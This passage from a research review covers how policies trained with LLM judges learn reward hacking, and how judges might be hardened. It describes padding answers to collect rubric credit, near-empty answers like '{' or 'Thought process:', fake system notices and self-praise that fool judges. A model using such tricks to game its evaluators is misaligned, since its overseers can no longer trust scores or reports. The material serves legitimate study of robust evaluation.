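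They then made the models ignore certain directions when scoring. Ignoring style alone lowered the models' scores on their weakest patterns by 0.8 points on average. Ignoring each pattern's direction with style removed raised them by 5.3 points, and ignoring the full directions raised them by 16.7. The patterns therefore overlap with general style but also involve something else. This test didn't compare the patterns with each other, so two of them could still be the same weakness.

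A more direct test would be to check whether two cues fool a judge on the same pairs. If "elaboration" and "explanation" nearly always change the same verdicts, and neither has an effect once length is fixed, they should count as one entry. If they change different verdicts, the longer list is justified.

### What a sound taxonomy needs

A taxonomy should divide its subject by one principle, or its categories will overlap and leave gaps. None of these catalogues does so. In Park and colleagues' list, length and concreteness are features a writer can add to almost any answer, while empty reference and nested instruction are ways of getting the task wrong. CALM marks whether each bias relates to the answers, to their meaning or to the judge's instructions, but refinement awareness falls under all three and self-enhancement under none. HARVE sorts its legal pairs by their flaw and most of the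 LLMBar pairs by how they were made. BiasScope takes its bias names from one model's analysis of another model's explanations.

Grouping the patterns by where the cue appears would work better. A cue can be in the judge's instructions, in the user's message, in the wording of the answer or in a mismatch between the message and the answer. This would put claimed majorities, citations and invented summaries in different groups and show who can exploit each one.

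Definitions should also be clear enough that two people would label the same answer alike. An answer that cites an invented study could be concreteness to Park and colleagues, authority bias in CALM, and authority, "false authority" or "specificity" bias in BiasScope. To test the definitions, researchers can give people unlabelled pairs and see how often they choose the same category. Park and colleagues and HARVE's reviewers only checked each pair against its intended label, which is easier than choosing a label without seeing one first. JudgeBench-Pro's annotators agreed very closely (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they were mainly checking whether the answers were equivalent, not naming biases.

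Each cue also needs to be tested in both the better and the worse answer. Park and colleagues' benchmark, BiasScope and HARVE put the cue only in the wrong answer. A judge that penalized every citation would do well on all three but would be useless for grading a research summary. CALM varies the placement, but not systematically, since its main tests lengthen only the worse answer and add emotion only to the better one. Those tests would miss a bias against padding, like the one Lukassen and colleagues found.

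The harmless case depends on the pattern. For a fake citation, it is a pair in which the better answer has a genuine citation. For an empty reference, it is the same summary with the article present. For a near-empty answer, it is a full and correct solution that begins with "Thought process:". A judge has resisted a pattern only if it judges both the pattern and its harmless case correctly.

Finally, real answers combine patterns. A padded answer often has headings, figures and a confident tone as well, yet most tests in these catalogues cover one pattern at a time. To measure a combination of two, a researcher needs four versions of an answer: one plain, one with each pattern alone and one with both. Suppose a fake citation alone adds 5 wrong verdicts per 100, headings alone add 5, and the two together add 18. Testing each pattern separately would miss the extra 8 that come from the combination.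 Six patterns give 15 pairs to test and twelve give 66, so it makes sense to start with the pairs that occur most often in models' ordinary answers.

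## Which patterns does a model learn when a judge sets its reward?

Most of the misleading answers in these catalogues came from people or models that set out to test a judge. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes the answers and learns to write more of the kinds the judge scores highly. A pattern that fools the judge only occasionally can spread to most of the policy's answers, while a more serious weakness may never matter because the policy never writes anything that exploits it.

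### How a judge's scores change a policy

The training runs in this section by four research teams all use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). At each training step, the policy writes several answers to each prompt, typically 8 or 16, and the judge scores all of them. GRPO then compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

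Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a judge accepts one of eight answers, giving it a reward of 1, and gives the other seven 0. The accepted answer has an advantage of about 2.5 and the others −0.35 each. If the judge accepts six of the eight, each accepted answer has an advantage of only 0.54. If all eight get the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

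The calculation uses only the scores, so a wrong answer that the judge accepts by mistake is reinforced as strongly as a correct one.

### Why a rubric rewards extra text

When no program can check an answer, developers often have the judge mark it against a rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to turn those marks into a reward. Each criterion has a weight w, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it shouldn't. The judge gives a mark g of 1 if the criterion describes the answer and 0 if it doesn't.

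reward = [sum of w · g over the positive criteria + sum of |w| · (1 − g) over the negative criteria] / sum of |w| over all criteria

If all the weights are positive, this becomes:

reward = sum of w · g / sum of w

A rubric for the question about cooking dried kidney beans might give 3 points for soaking the beans, 5 for boiling them hard, 1 for suggesting a dish and 1 for explaining how to store leftovers. An answer that covers only soaking and boiling scores 8 out of 10, or 0.8. Adding a chilli recipe and a note about the fridge raises the score to 1.0, although the user asked for neither. Adding a paragraph on the history of bean farming would not lower the score, and neither would a false claim that canned beans need soaking too.

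In general, if every criterion awards points for something the answer contains, extra text can gain points but never lose them, as long as it doesn't retract what the answer already says. With a penalty, extra text can also lose points. If a fifth criterion deducts 4 points for false claims about beans, the short answer scores 12/14, or 0.86, and the long answer with the false claim scores 10/14, or 0.71.

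Every criterion in Mahmoud and colleagues' training data has a positive weight. The researchers used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria by what the judge has to check. Criteria that require the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing, carried 90.2% of the weight. Another 8.6% went to criteria that extra text can violate, such as "The answer contains no medically incorrect statements". Adding text can therefore lose points under these rubrics, but it can gain far more.

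### New points that other judges reject

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on medical and scientific questions. In each field, they trained it once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They checked the points these judges awarded using a panel of three frontier models from different families: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

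Every 25 training steps, they looked for new credits, meaning criteria that the training judge now marked as met but hadn't at the previous check. They then calculated how many of these credits the whole panel rejected:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject / weight of all new credits

| Training run | Judge's agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate | Growth in answer length |
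|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% | 4.1 times |
| Science, weak judge | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% | 2.4 times |
| Medicine, strong judge | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 2.8 times |
| Science, strong judge | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend | 1.6 times |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, roughly two thirds of the newly earned credit was for things that none of the three stronger judges could find in the answer. With larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, this share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

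The rate could rise even if the policy learned no new ways to fool the judge, because once it has earned the easy points legitimately, the judge's mistakes account for more of the points that remain. Other results suggest that this is at most part of the explanation. In the medical run, the weak judge's rewards kept rising until the end, while the panel's score for the same answers rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.316.

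Even with the weak judge, the policy ended up better than it started on both measures, but later training seems to have taught it mostly how to earn undeserved credit.

The researchers had GPT-5.4 describe why the training judge had gone wrong in each of 53,447 cases, and sorted the descriptions into three types:

- Partial credit (36.0%). The criterion has several parts and the judge accepts an answer that meets only some of them. For example, the rubric asks for soaking the beans and throwing away the water, but the answer mentions only the soaking.
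- Unstated content (34.6%). The judge fills in something that the answer leaves out. The answer says to boil the beans hard, and the judge gives credit for explaining that this destroys a toxin.
- Loose matching (29.4%). The judge accepts something related to the required point. The rubric asks for ten minutes of hard boiling and the answer says to cook the beans thoroughly.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. Those proportions also changed little during training, so the policy wasn't moving from one kind of error to another. In all three types, the judge rewards an answer for touching on a topic without making the required point, which would favour a policy that mentions many things briefly.

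Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell, without using the panel, when useful learning had stopped. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. During useful training, that likelihood rose towards the likelihood with the rubric. The gap between the two tracked the panel's score closely in all four runs, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak score.

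This test also shows that the policy needed to learn little about medicine to score well. With the rubric in its prompt, the untrained model already scored 0.75 with the panel, about twice the highest score the weak-judge run reached without the rubric. Much of what a model can learn from rubric training is therefore which criteria rubrics tend to include.

### The same judges with and without the rubric

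A judge that applies the rubric perfectly can still reward a worse answer if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on the medical model trained with the strong judge. The three panel models compared its answers with the untrained model's, first with the rubric and then without it. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

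The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The policy met more of the criteria that require something to be present (42.5% of their weight, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of those that require something to be absent (49.6%, down from 51.6%). The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor (60.4%, up from 25.6%). A policy can add such a sentence to almost any medical answer without knowing anything about the condition. The gain on specific factual statements was only about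 13 points.

Longer answers to a prompt tended to meet more of the presence criteria, with a correlation of 0.53 after removing differences between prompts. The correlation was zero for the absence criteria. Answers that met more presence criteria also contained more false claims, apparently mainly because they made more claims overall. The share of their claims that were false was no higher.

These correlations don't prove that the rubrics caused the growth in length. Testing that would require repeating the training with more of the weight on errors and irrelevant text. Each setting also had only one training run, so some of the differences between runs may be due to chance.

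The judges without a rubric weren't neutral either. Under their prompt, conciseness was one of the qualities to rate, and a long list with several errors should score lower than a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it counts against the kind of answer that the training produced. In the tests with padded solutions, some judges of 2026 also penalised padding. No people compared the two models' answers, and patients or doctors might have valued completeness more.

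Still, a drop of 0.85 in factual correctness is hard to attribute to a preference for short answers, and all three judges reported a drop. Quality fell less when the strong judge was used for training. By GPT-5.4's ratings, overall quality fell by 2.26 points after medical training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Even after science training with the strong judge, where the fall was smallest, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons with the untrained one.

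Training with the reward models of 2023 also made answers longer, because those models tended to score longer answers higher. Rubrics can have a similar effect even when the judge is not biased toward length, because the scoring formula favours answers that include more.

### The more accurate judge that failed in training

In mathematics, the judge usually only has to decide whether an answer matches the known solution. A program can do this, but Huang and colleagues found that common programs rejected about 14% of correct answers because of unfamiliar formatting. In their training runs, a program therefore checked each answer first, and a small LLM judge rechecked the ones the program rejected.

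When the judge was an ordinary model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the policy's average score on six mathematics benchmarks reached 57.3%, compared with 55.0% when it trained with the program alone.

The researchers then fine-tuned the judge to make it more accurate. On difficult answers, it recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of those it accepted were correct, up from 68%. But after about 450 training steps with this judge, the reward jumped, while the scores GPT-4o gave to samples of the same answers kept falling. The policy had learned to write a single "{" or a long string of gibberish instead of a solution, and the fine-tuned judge was accepting it. The best version of the policy, saved before the collapse, scored only 55.6%.

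Testing the judges before training would not have predicted this. Across a broad set of empty symbols, the fine-tuned judge accepted 29.5% and the original 23.6%, yet the policy never exploited the original. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to find the original judge's flaws. They also trained a policy with xVerify, a judge that gives a verdict without writing reasoning first. xVerify's rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. This may be because xVerify writes no reasoning that a misleading answer could steer, or because of how it was trained.

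### Predicting which pattern comes first

A policy can only learn a pattern that it sometimes writes and that the judge sometimes accepts. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two into a prediction that they can make before training starts:

exposure = share of the policy's answers with the pattern × share of these that the judge accepts × answers per training step

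Their runs produced 256 answers per step. Suppose 2% of the answers contain one pattern and the judge accepts it 60% of the time. That pattern earns about 3 rewards per step (256 × 0.02 × 0.6). A second pattern appears in 0.5% of the answers and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, so it earns about 1. The policy should therefore learn the first pattern sooner, even though the second is more likely to fool the judge when it appears.

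To test the prediction, Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. They studied 14 patterns, mostly from Huang and colleagues' list, including "{", "Thought process:" and unsupported claims that the answer is correct. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original policy contained one of these patterns.

The researchers therefore planted the patterns before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with the 14 patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of these examples, and the researchers rotated the shares across three versions of the policy. This let a pattern be rare in one version and common in another, while each judge's tendency to accept it stayed the same.

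They did 36 training runs of 300 steps each, with seven judges. They counted a pattern as exploited if wrong answers that contained it and got past the judge rose by at least 5 percentage points as a share of test answers. This happened in 12 runs. In all 12, the pattern with the highest exposure was exploited first. The pattern the judge accepted most often came first in only 6 runs, and the one the policy wrote most often came first in 2.

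In the main runs, the planted patterns made up an artificially large share of the fine-tuning examples, about a quarter. In six further runs, the researchers planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that one pattern was more common and the judge accepted the other more often, and recorded their predictions in advance. The table shows three of these runs.

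| Judge | Planted pattern | Share of answers | Judge accepts | Exposure | Exploited from step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that "advanced algorithms" confirm the answer | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | 60 |
| | Claim that theorems prove the answer | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | never |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.6% | 69% | 4.6 | 40 |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.6% | 86% | 1.2 | 170 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that theorems prove the answer | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | 60 |
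| | Fake system notice | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | never |

In the first two runs, the model exploited the more common pattern first, although the judge accepted the other more often. In the third, it exploited the less common pattern first because the judge accepted that pattern three times as often. In all six runs, the model first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure.

It also predicted roughly when the exploitation would start. In the main runs, a pattern took over after it had received between 234 and 804 rewards, so doubling its exposure about halved the time before it took over. In the runs with two patterns, exploitation began at 62% to 73% of the predicted number of steps.

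The prediction covers only the first pattern, and a second one can replace it. In the run with Qwen2.5-7B, "{" took over at step 40, but "Thought process:" replaced it by the end of training. Once nearly every answer in a group is "{", the group's average reward is close to 69%, the rate at which the judge accepts "{". Only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can then have a positive advantage on average. The judge accepts "Thought process:" more often, so training can reinforce it if the policy still writes it occasionally.

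Similarly, when the researchers automatically rejected the pattern that had won an earlier run, the policy switched to another, and exploitation started only 10 or 20 steps later. Exposure correctly predicted the winning pattern in three of four such runs.

Lyu and colleagues also retested the two judges from the earlier puzzle. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original judge in one, although the fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%). The two judges differed far more on the strings the policy wrote than on the broader set of empty symbols. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems and the original on 13%. High accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore weak evidence of how a judge treats a rare, strange answer that training can make common.

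### Why exploitation began on hard problems

All the exploitation in Lyu and colleagues' main runs happened on hard problems, which the original policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, no pattern took over, even at exposures as high as 9.4.

The advantage formula may explain this. On a hard problem, the judge accepts about one answer in five, so an accepted "{" stands out from its group and has an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On an easy problem, the judge accepts about two thirds of the answers, so an accepted "{" has an advantage of only 0.7 to 0.8. One successful trick therefore changes the policy about 2.6 times as much on a hard problem. The two sets of problems also came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

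This is awkward for developers, who tend to train on problems that a policy can't yet solve reliably.

### How far the prediction reaches

The evidence comes from one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers had planted the patterns. Without planting, the exposure of all 14 patterns together would have been below 0.03 rewards per step, while the lowest exposure at which any pattern took over in the main runs was 1.9. Three control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation within 300 steps. Huang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter policy did find "{" on its own, so a larger policy or a longer run could behave differently, and might also turn up patterns that no one has listed.

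Some newer judges still accept near-empty answers. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 2026, accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems, though it rejected almost everything else. Qwen3.8-27B, also from 2026, accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% and "True" on 0.4%, and never accepted any of the other strings. The researchers didn't train against Qwen3.8-27B because every exposure would have been too low for exploitation to be likely.

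The same reasoning may explain why training so often leads to longer answers. A policy rarely writes a lone "{", but its answers constantly differ by a sentence in length or in whether they end with advice to see a doctor. If the judge tends to give the longer version an extra point, the policy is rewarded for length from the first step. Some patterns in the OffsetBias catalogue have fewer chances to appear. For example, a policy can invent the contents of a missing article only if some training prompts refer to an article they don't include. None of these training studies tests this explanation.

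### Biases planted in a judge

In real training, it is hard to tell when a rising score stops reflecting better answers, since the judge has several biases at once and nobody knows the true quality of each answer. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by planting a known bias in the judge. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses two judges. One scores the answer against the rubric, and the other only checks whether the answer has a chosen feature:

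reward = rubric score + 0.5 if the feature is present

The researchers record the two parts separately, so they can see when the policy starts to collect the bonus without improving its rubric score. The first judge may also have biases, so its score is a reference point and not a measure of true quality.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following, using the VerInstruct dataset, and on the medical conversations in HealthBench. The planted biases favoured particular words, friendly closing phrases, a fixed three-part format or praise of the answer itself. The researchers considered exploitation to have begun once the total reward had clearly diverged from the rubric score and the favoured feature had become common among the top-scoring answers.

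| Planted bias | Training data | Exploited from step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly closing phrases | HealthBench | 68 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 91 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 116 | 1.09 |
| Three-part format | VerInstruct | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 0.53 |

The policy didn't exploit the bias during the run in the other two settings, friendly phrases on VerInstruct and the fixed format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that it rarely wrote such answers to begin with, which would fit the idea of exposure.

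They explain the timing with the odds ratio, which compares how common the feature was among successful and unsuccessful answers in the first 60 steps. A value of 1 means the feature was equally common in both, and a value below 1 means it was more common in the unsuccessful ones. Early in training, the policy mainly learns to write successful answers, so it also picks up features that tend to accompany them. Self-praise appeared mostly in poor answers, so learning the task initially discouraged it.

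Within each dataset, the biases appear in the order this explanation predicts. But there are only three runs per dataset, and the order doesn't hold when the two datasets are combined. For example, the bias for particular words on VerInstruct has the highest odds ratio but is only the third to appear. Changing the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0 in some settings didn't change the general relationship.

Once the policy found a bias, its use of the feature usually rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The three-part format spread more slowly, probably because it was hard for such a small model to write. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the format correctly in 66% of attempts and each of the others in at least 95%.

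### What the policy loses

Wang and colleagues then compared these policies with ones trained on the same data without a planted bias. They evaluated the policies trained on VerInstruct with IFBench, which tests how well models follow precise instructions, and the others with HealthBench.

| Bias during training | IFBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| No planted bias | 33.3 | 47.4 |
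| Particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Three-part format | 27.3 | not exploited |
| Friendly closing phrases | not exploited | 43.2 |
| Self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

Self-praise took the longest to appear and did the most harm, leaving the model clearly worse on both tests than before training. On HealthBench, the models trained with the other two biases still improved slightly on the original, but less than they would have with a judge without those biases.

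An ordinary benchmark with an LLM judge might not reveal the damage, and a developer who checked only that score could easily keep the worse model. On Arena-Hard, the policy that had learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without a planted bias and 10.3 for the original model. The differences are small, but the self-praising policy scored highest. The researchers suggest that the learned patterns also earn higher scores from the judge that Arena-Hard uses.

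Reading the policy's answers doesn't always reveal reward hacking either. The researchers gave a language model samples of answers and written reasoning from 16 points in each run and asked whether they showed signs of it. The model missed the hacking in three of the six runs. A friendly closing line looks harmless in a single answer and becomes suspicious only when nearly every answer ends with one. An AI agent that could compare early and late answers and count recurring phrases detected the hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when it began were off by 20 steps on average.

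CHERRL shows how a policy reacts to a bias that is certain to be present and earns a large bonus, but it doesn't show how common such biases are in real judges. Self-praise has also appeared in training when no one had planted a bias toward it. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for training models to follow complex instructions, in which a specially trained judge marks each answer against a rubric. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, the models in that project began to add irrelevant material and long evaluations of their own answers, which led the judge to mark the criteria as met.

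## Which remedies make a judge harder to game?

Developers can retrain the judge, change the procedure around it, or change how its verdicts become a reward. The length-controlled win rate instead adjusts the benchmark score afterwards and leaves the judge unchanged.

Researchers have tested most of these remedies only on fixed sets of answers. Training is a harder test because the policy can search for another weakness, as one did after Lyu and colleagues blocked a pattern it had exploited.

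### Retraining the judge on polished wrong answers

Park and colleagues designed the 8,504 OffsetBias pairs so that the worse answer in each would look better. They took instructions from four public datasets and used two methods to create the pairs.

The off-topic method produced 3,062 pairs. GPT-4 wrote a second instruction that resembled the original but set a different task, and checked that the two differed. GPT-4 then answered the second instruction, and its response was used as the bad answer to the original. The good answer came from GPT-3.5 or the source dataset, so it was usually plainer than the bad one.

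The erroneous method produced the other 5,442. GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote an answer with a deliberate flaw: a wrong fact, an incomplete answer, irrelevant material, a missing point or a slight departure from the instruction. The models' example of a wrong fact was a fluent description of the kookaburra, an Australian bird, as native to Korea. GPT-4 checked that each flawed answer was wrong, and the good answers came from the source dataset.

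The researchers then dropped every pair that both GPT-3.5 and their own Llama 3 8B judge got right. That judge had already been trained on ordinary preference data. Together, the checks removed about 60% of what the models had generated.

The table shows accuracy on EvalBiasBench before and after they added the pairs to the training data.

| Pattern | Judge, before | Judge, after | Reward model, before | Reward model, after |
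|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 76.5% | 85.3% | 41.2% | 82.4% |
| Concreteness | 92.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 92.9% |
| Empty reference | 34.6% | 92.3% | 53.8% | 46.2% |
| Content continuation | 83.3% | 95.8% | 91.7% | 100.0% |
| Nested instruction | 29.2% | 50.0% | 58.3% | 83.3% |
| Familiar knowledge | 75.0% | 83.3% | 91.7% | 58.3% |
| All six | 66.3% | 85.0% | 71.3% | 77.5% |

The judge gained 30 correct verdicts out of 160, and half of them came from the 13 empty-reference pairs. It's unclear why the judge improved on those pairs, since none of the deliberate flaws involves a missing text and the reward model got slightly worse on the same pattern.

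The judge's accuracy also rose on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, from 63.7% to 76.3%. The gain was large on GPTInst (73.4% to 91.8%), whose bad answers were made in nearly the same way as the off-topic ones, but tiny on GPTOut (59.6% to 60.6%). When the researchers left out the off-topic pairs, accuracy on all of LLMBar fell from 81.4% to 67.2%. Retraining therefore seems to help most against the kinds of error in the new pairs.

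Training the judge took about 30 hours on eight A100 graphics processors. This remedy is also unavailable to anyone using a closed model they can't retrain.

Park and colleagues admit that a collection of counter-examples adds a bias in the opposite direction, which may be an unstable solution. GPT-4 wrote 88% of the bad answers in the collection, so a judge could learn to reject GPT-4's style instead of looking for errors. They recommend using the pairs only to supplement other preference data.

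EvalBiasBench can't reveal such an overcorrection, because the attractive feature is always in the wrong answer. MT-Bench provides some evidence against one. GPT-4 is one of the six models whose answers it compares, and the judge's agreement with human labels on that benchmark rose from 73.7% to 77.9%. A judge that had simply learned to penalize GPT-4's style would probably have done worse.

All of these results come from fixed pairs. The reward model would be the natural one to test in training, but the paper doesn't train a policy against it.

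### Having the judge reason before the verdict

Some models can write out their reasoning before they answer. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, switched this reasoning on and off in three small Qwen3 models. Reasoning raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench by 10.5 points and used 1.8 times as much computation. Instead showing it seven worked examples raised accuracy by 4.5 points and used about eight times as much computation.

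They also tested padding by having another model lengthen the worse answer. The judge's consistency was 73.9% without reasoning and 83.5% with it. Because only the worse answer was lengthened, a judge that always marked down padded answers would also look robust here. On safety questions, a written rubric did better than reasoning, at 95.3% compared with 87.7%.

Soumik's 2025 padding scores are less encouraging, since the step-by-step prompt moved four of the five judges towards the longer answer. Both findings can be right. Jayarao and colleagues used questions with checkable answers, so reasoning could expose the error in the longer one. Soumik's two answers had the same content, so there was no error to find, and a detailed analysis may have given the judge more to praise in the longer text.

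Step-by-step analysis reduced the preference for markdown. The bias score fell from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4.

### Combining several fixes

Soumik compared nine ways of running a judge, including a simple prompt. The method that worked best on MT-Bench combines a step-by-step analysis with scores on five criteria. It runs the judge twice per pair, once with the answers in each order, and calls a tie if the verdicts differ. The two calls cost about 0.1 cents with Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 1.5 cents with Claude Sonnet 4.

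The first figure in each table cell is for the simple prompt and the second is for the combined method. A padding score above zero means a preference for the longer answer.

| Judge | Agreement with people on MT-Bench | Accuracy on LLMBar | Padding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% → 69.5% | 74.0% → 78.0% | −0.12 → +0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% → 71.0% | 80.0% → 81.0% | +0.24 → +0.36 |
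| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% → 69.5% | 66.5% → 53.5% | +0.44 → +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% → 65.7% | 73.4% → 65.3% | −0.04 → +0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% → 65.5% | 83.5% → 76.5% | +0.40 → +0.32 |

Agreement with people rose for four of the five judges, and so did the bias towards longer answers. With the combined method, Llama 3.3 70B agreed more with people but also became easier to sway with padding, which the first column alone does not show.

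Part of the gain on MT-Bench comes from calling more ties. People called a tie in 24% of the comparisons, while Gemini 2.5 Flash called one in 4% with the simple prompt and 16% with the combined method. LLMBar has no ties, so calling more of them can't help there.

Soumik tested these methods on padding, markdown, answer order and judges' preference for particular models' answers. The controlled pairs don't cover missing texts, nested instructions or invented citations, and no model was trained against any of the methods.

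### Showing the judge a reference answer

RefEval, a method from Shi and colleagues, gives the judge a reference answer to compare with the two candidates. It also tells the judge how to use the reference, for instance to check facts against it and to mark down material that goes beyond it. GPT-4o wrote the references, and the judges were 11 weaker open-weight models.

| Prompt | Average of five test sets | LLMBar adversarial | MT-Bench |
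|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar's basic prompt | 72.3% | 61.7% | 74.6% |
| RefEval's authors' prompt, no reference | 73.7% | 67.8% | 70.9% |
| LLMBar's prompt with a reference | 74.0% | 66.3% | 74.5% |
| RefEval | 79.1% | 74.9% | 76.7% |

About half of the 13-point gain on the adversarial pairs came from the new instructions and did not depend on a reference. Those instructions include a preference for brief answers, which may be why the new prompt did worse than the old one on MT-Bench's conversations unless the judges were also given a reference.

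Weak judges gained the most. Mistral 7B rose from 47.0% to 69.6% on average, and Llama 3.1 70B only from 85.2% to 85.9%.

Giving the judge reference answers requires a good answer for every instruction. These can be cheap, since 60,000 references from DeepSeek-V3 cost about $40. But the judge then depends on the model that wrote them. For example, if that model invents the contents of a missing article, the judge will favour the wrong answer.

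Shi and colleagues also used RefEval in training. A model wrote five answers to each instruction, judged them in pairs and then learned to prefer the best over the worst. Llama 3 8B reached a length-controlled win rate of 73.1% on AlpacaEval when it judged with reference answers, compared with 67.5% without them. This is a stronger test than fixed pairs, but the model wrote all its answers before this training began, so it could not find a weakness in the judge and return to it, as a policy can in reinforcement learning. Other LLM judges measured the win rate, so a pattern that appeals to LLM judges in general could have raised it.

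### Checking the verdict with a second model

A second model can check the judge's verdict for bias. Yang, Bao and colleagues, in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, trained such a detector in four sizes. It writes an analysis of the verdict and decides whether the verdict is biased. If so, the judge reads the analysis and chooses again.

The detector was tested with eight LLM judges from 2024 for biases involving length, answer order, claims of majority support and emotional tone. In the length test, the right answer to a school mathematics problem was only the final number, while the wrong answer was a full worked solution by a weak model. The 8-billion-parameter detector raised the judges' accuracy by an average of 37 percentage points, with Llama 3.1 8B rising from 20.2% to 92.0%.

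On LLMBar, the same detector raised the average only from 68.1% to 69.1%, so most of the gain didn't carry over to less extreme pairs. The 14-billion-parameter detector raised it to 79.2%. Llama 3.1 8B and the 405-billion-parameter version both scored 79.8% with this detector, although they had been 21 points apart without it. This suggests that the larger detector was partly doing the judging itself.

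A detector trained on short right answers might learn to favour short answers. To test for this, the researchers built a set in which the longer answer was always right. A version trained to give only a yes-or-no label got every case wrong, while the version that wrote an analysis still performed well. Each check took 1.5 seconds on average and cost about a quarter of a cent.

In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) used an ordinary model as the auditor. Qwen2.5-72B first answered multiple-choice exam questions whose prompts included a misleading cue: a claimed majority, an expert's endorsement, an irrelevant remark or the user's own opinion. The auditor then read the question, the cue and Qwen's reasoning, and gave the final answer. None of the cues was a longer answer, a missing text or a nested instruction.

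Qwen answered 80.5% of the test questions correctly without an auditor and 82.4% with GPT-4o as the auditor. Accuracy rose to 88.4% when GLM-5 audited prompts containing the user's opinion and GPT-4o audited prompts containing the other cues. Choosing the auditor by cue requires knowing in advance which cue a prompt contains, and the extra call to the auditor roughly doubles the response time.

Adding an auditor can make judgments much less accurate if the auditor is poorly chosen. When the prompt contained a claimed majority, Qwen alone was right 83.0% of the time and Kimi K2.5 alone 87.5%, but when Kimi checked Qwen's reasoning, it was right only 40.0% of the time. Correcting another model's mistake apparently takes a different skill from resisting a cue.

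The audit also may not be worth the extra call. Kimi K2.5 alone averaged 88.6% over the four cues, about the same as the best combination of two models. Wang, Lou and colleagues assume that the developer has to keep the original judge, perhaps because of its price or a contract, but a developer who is free to choose could switch judges instead.

Both checking methods were tested on fixed questions. In training, the policy would be rewarded for answers that both the judge and the second model accept. Fooling both should be harder than fooling the judge alone, but a pattern that fools both would still be rewarded.

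### Dropping part of the rubric at each training step

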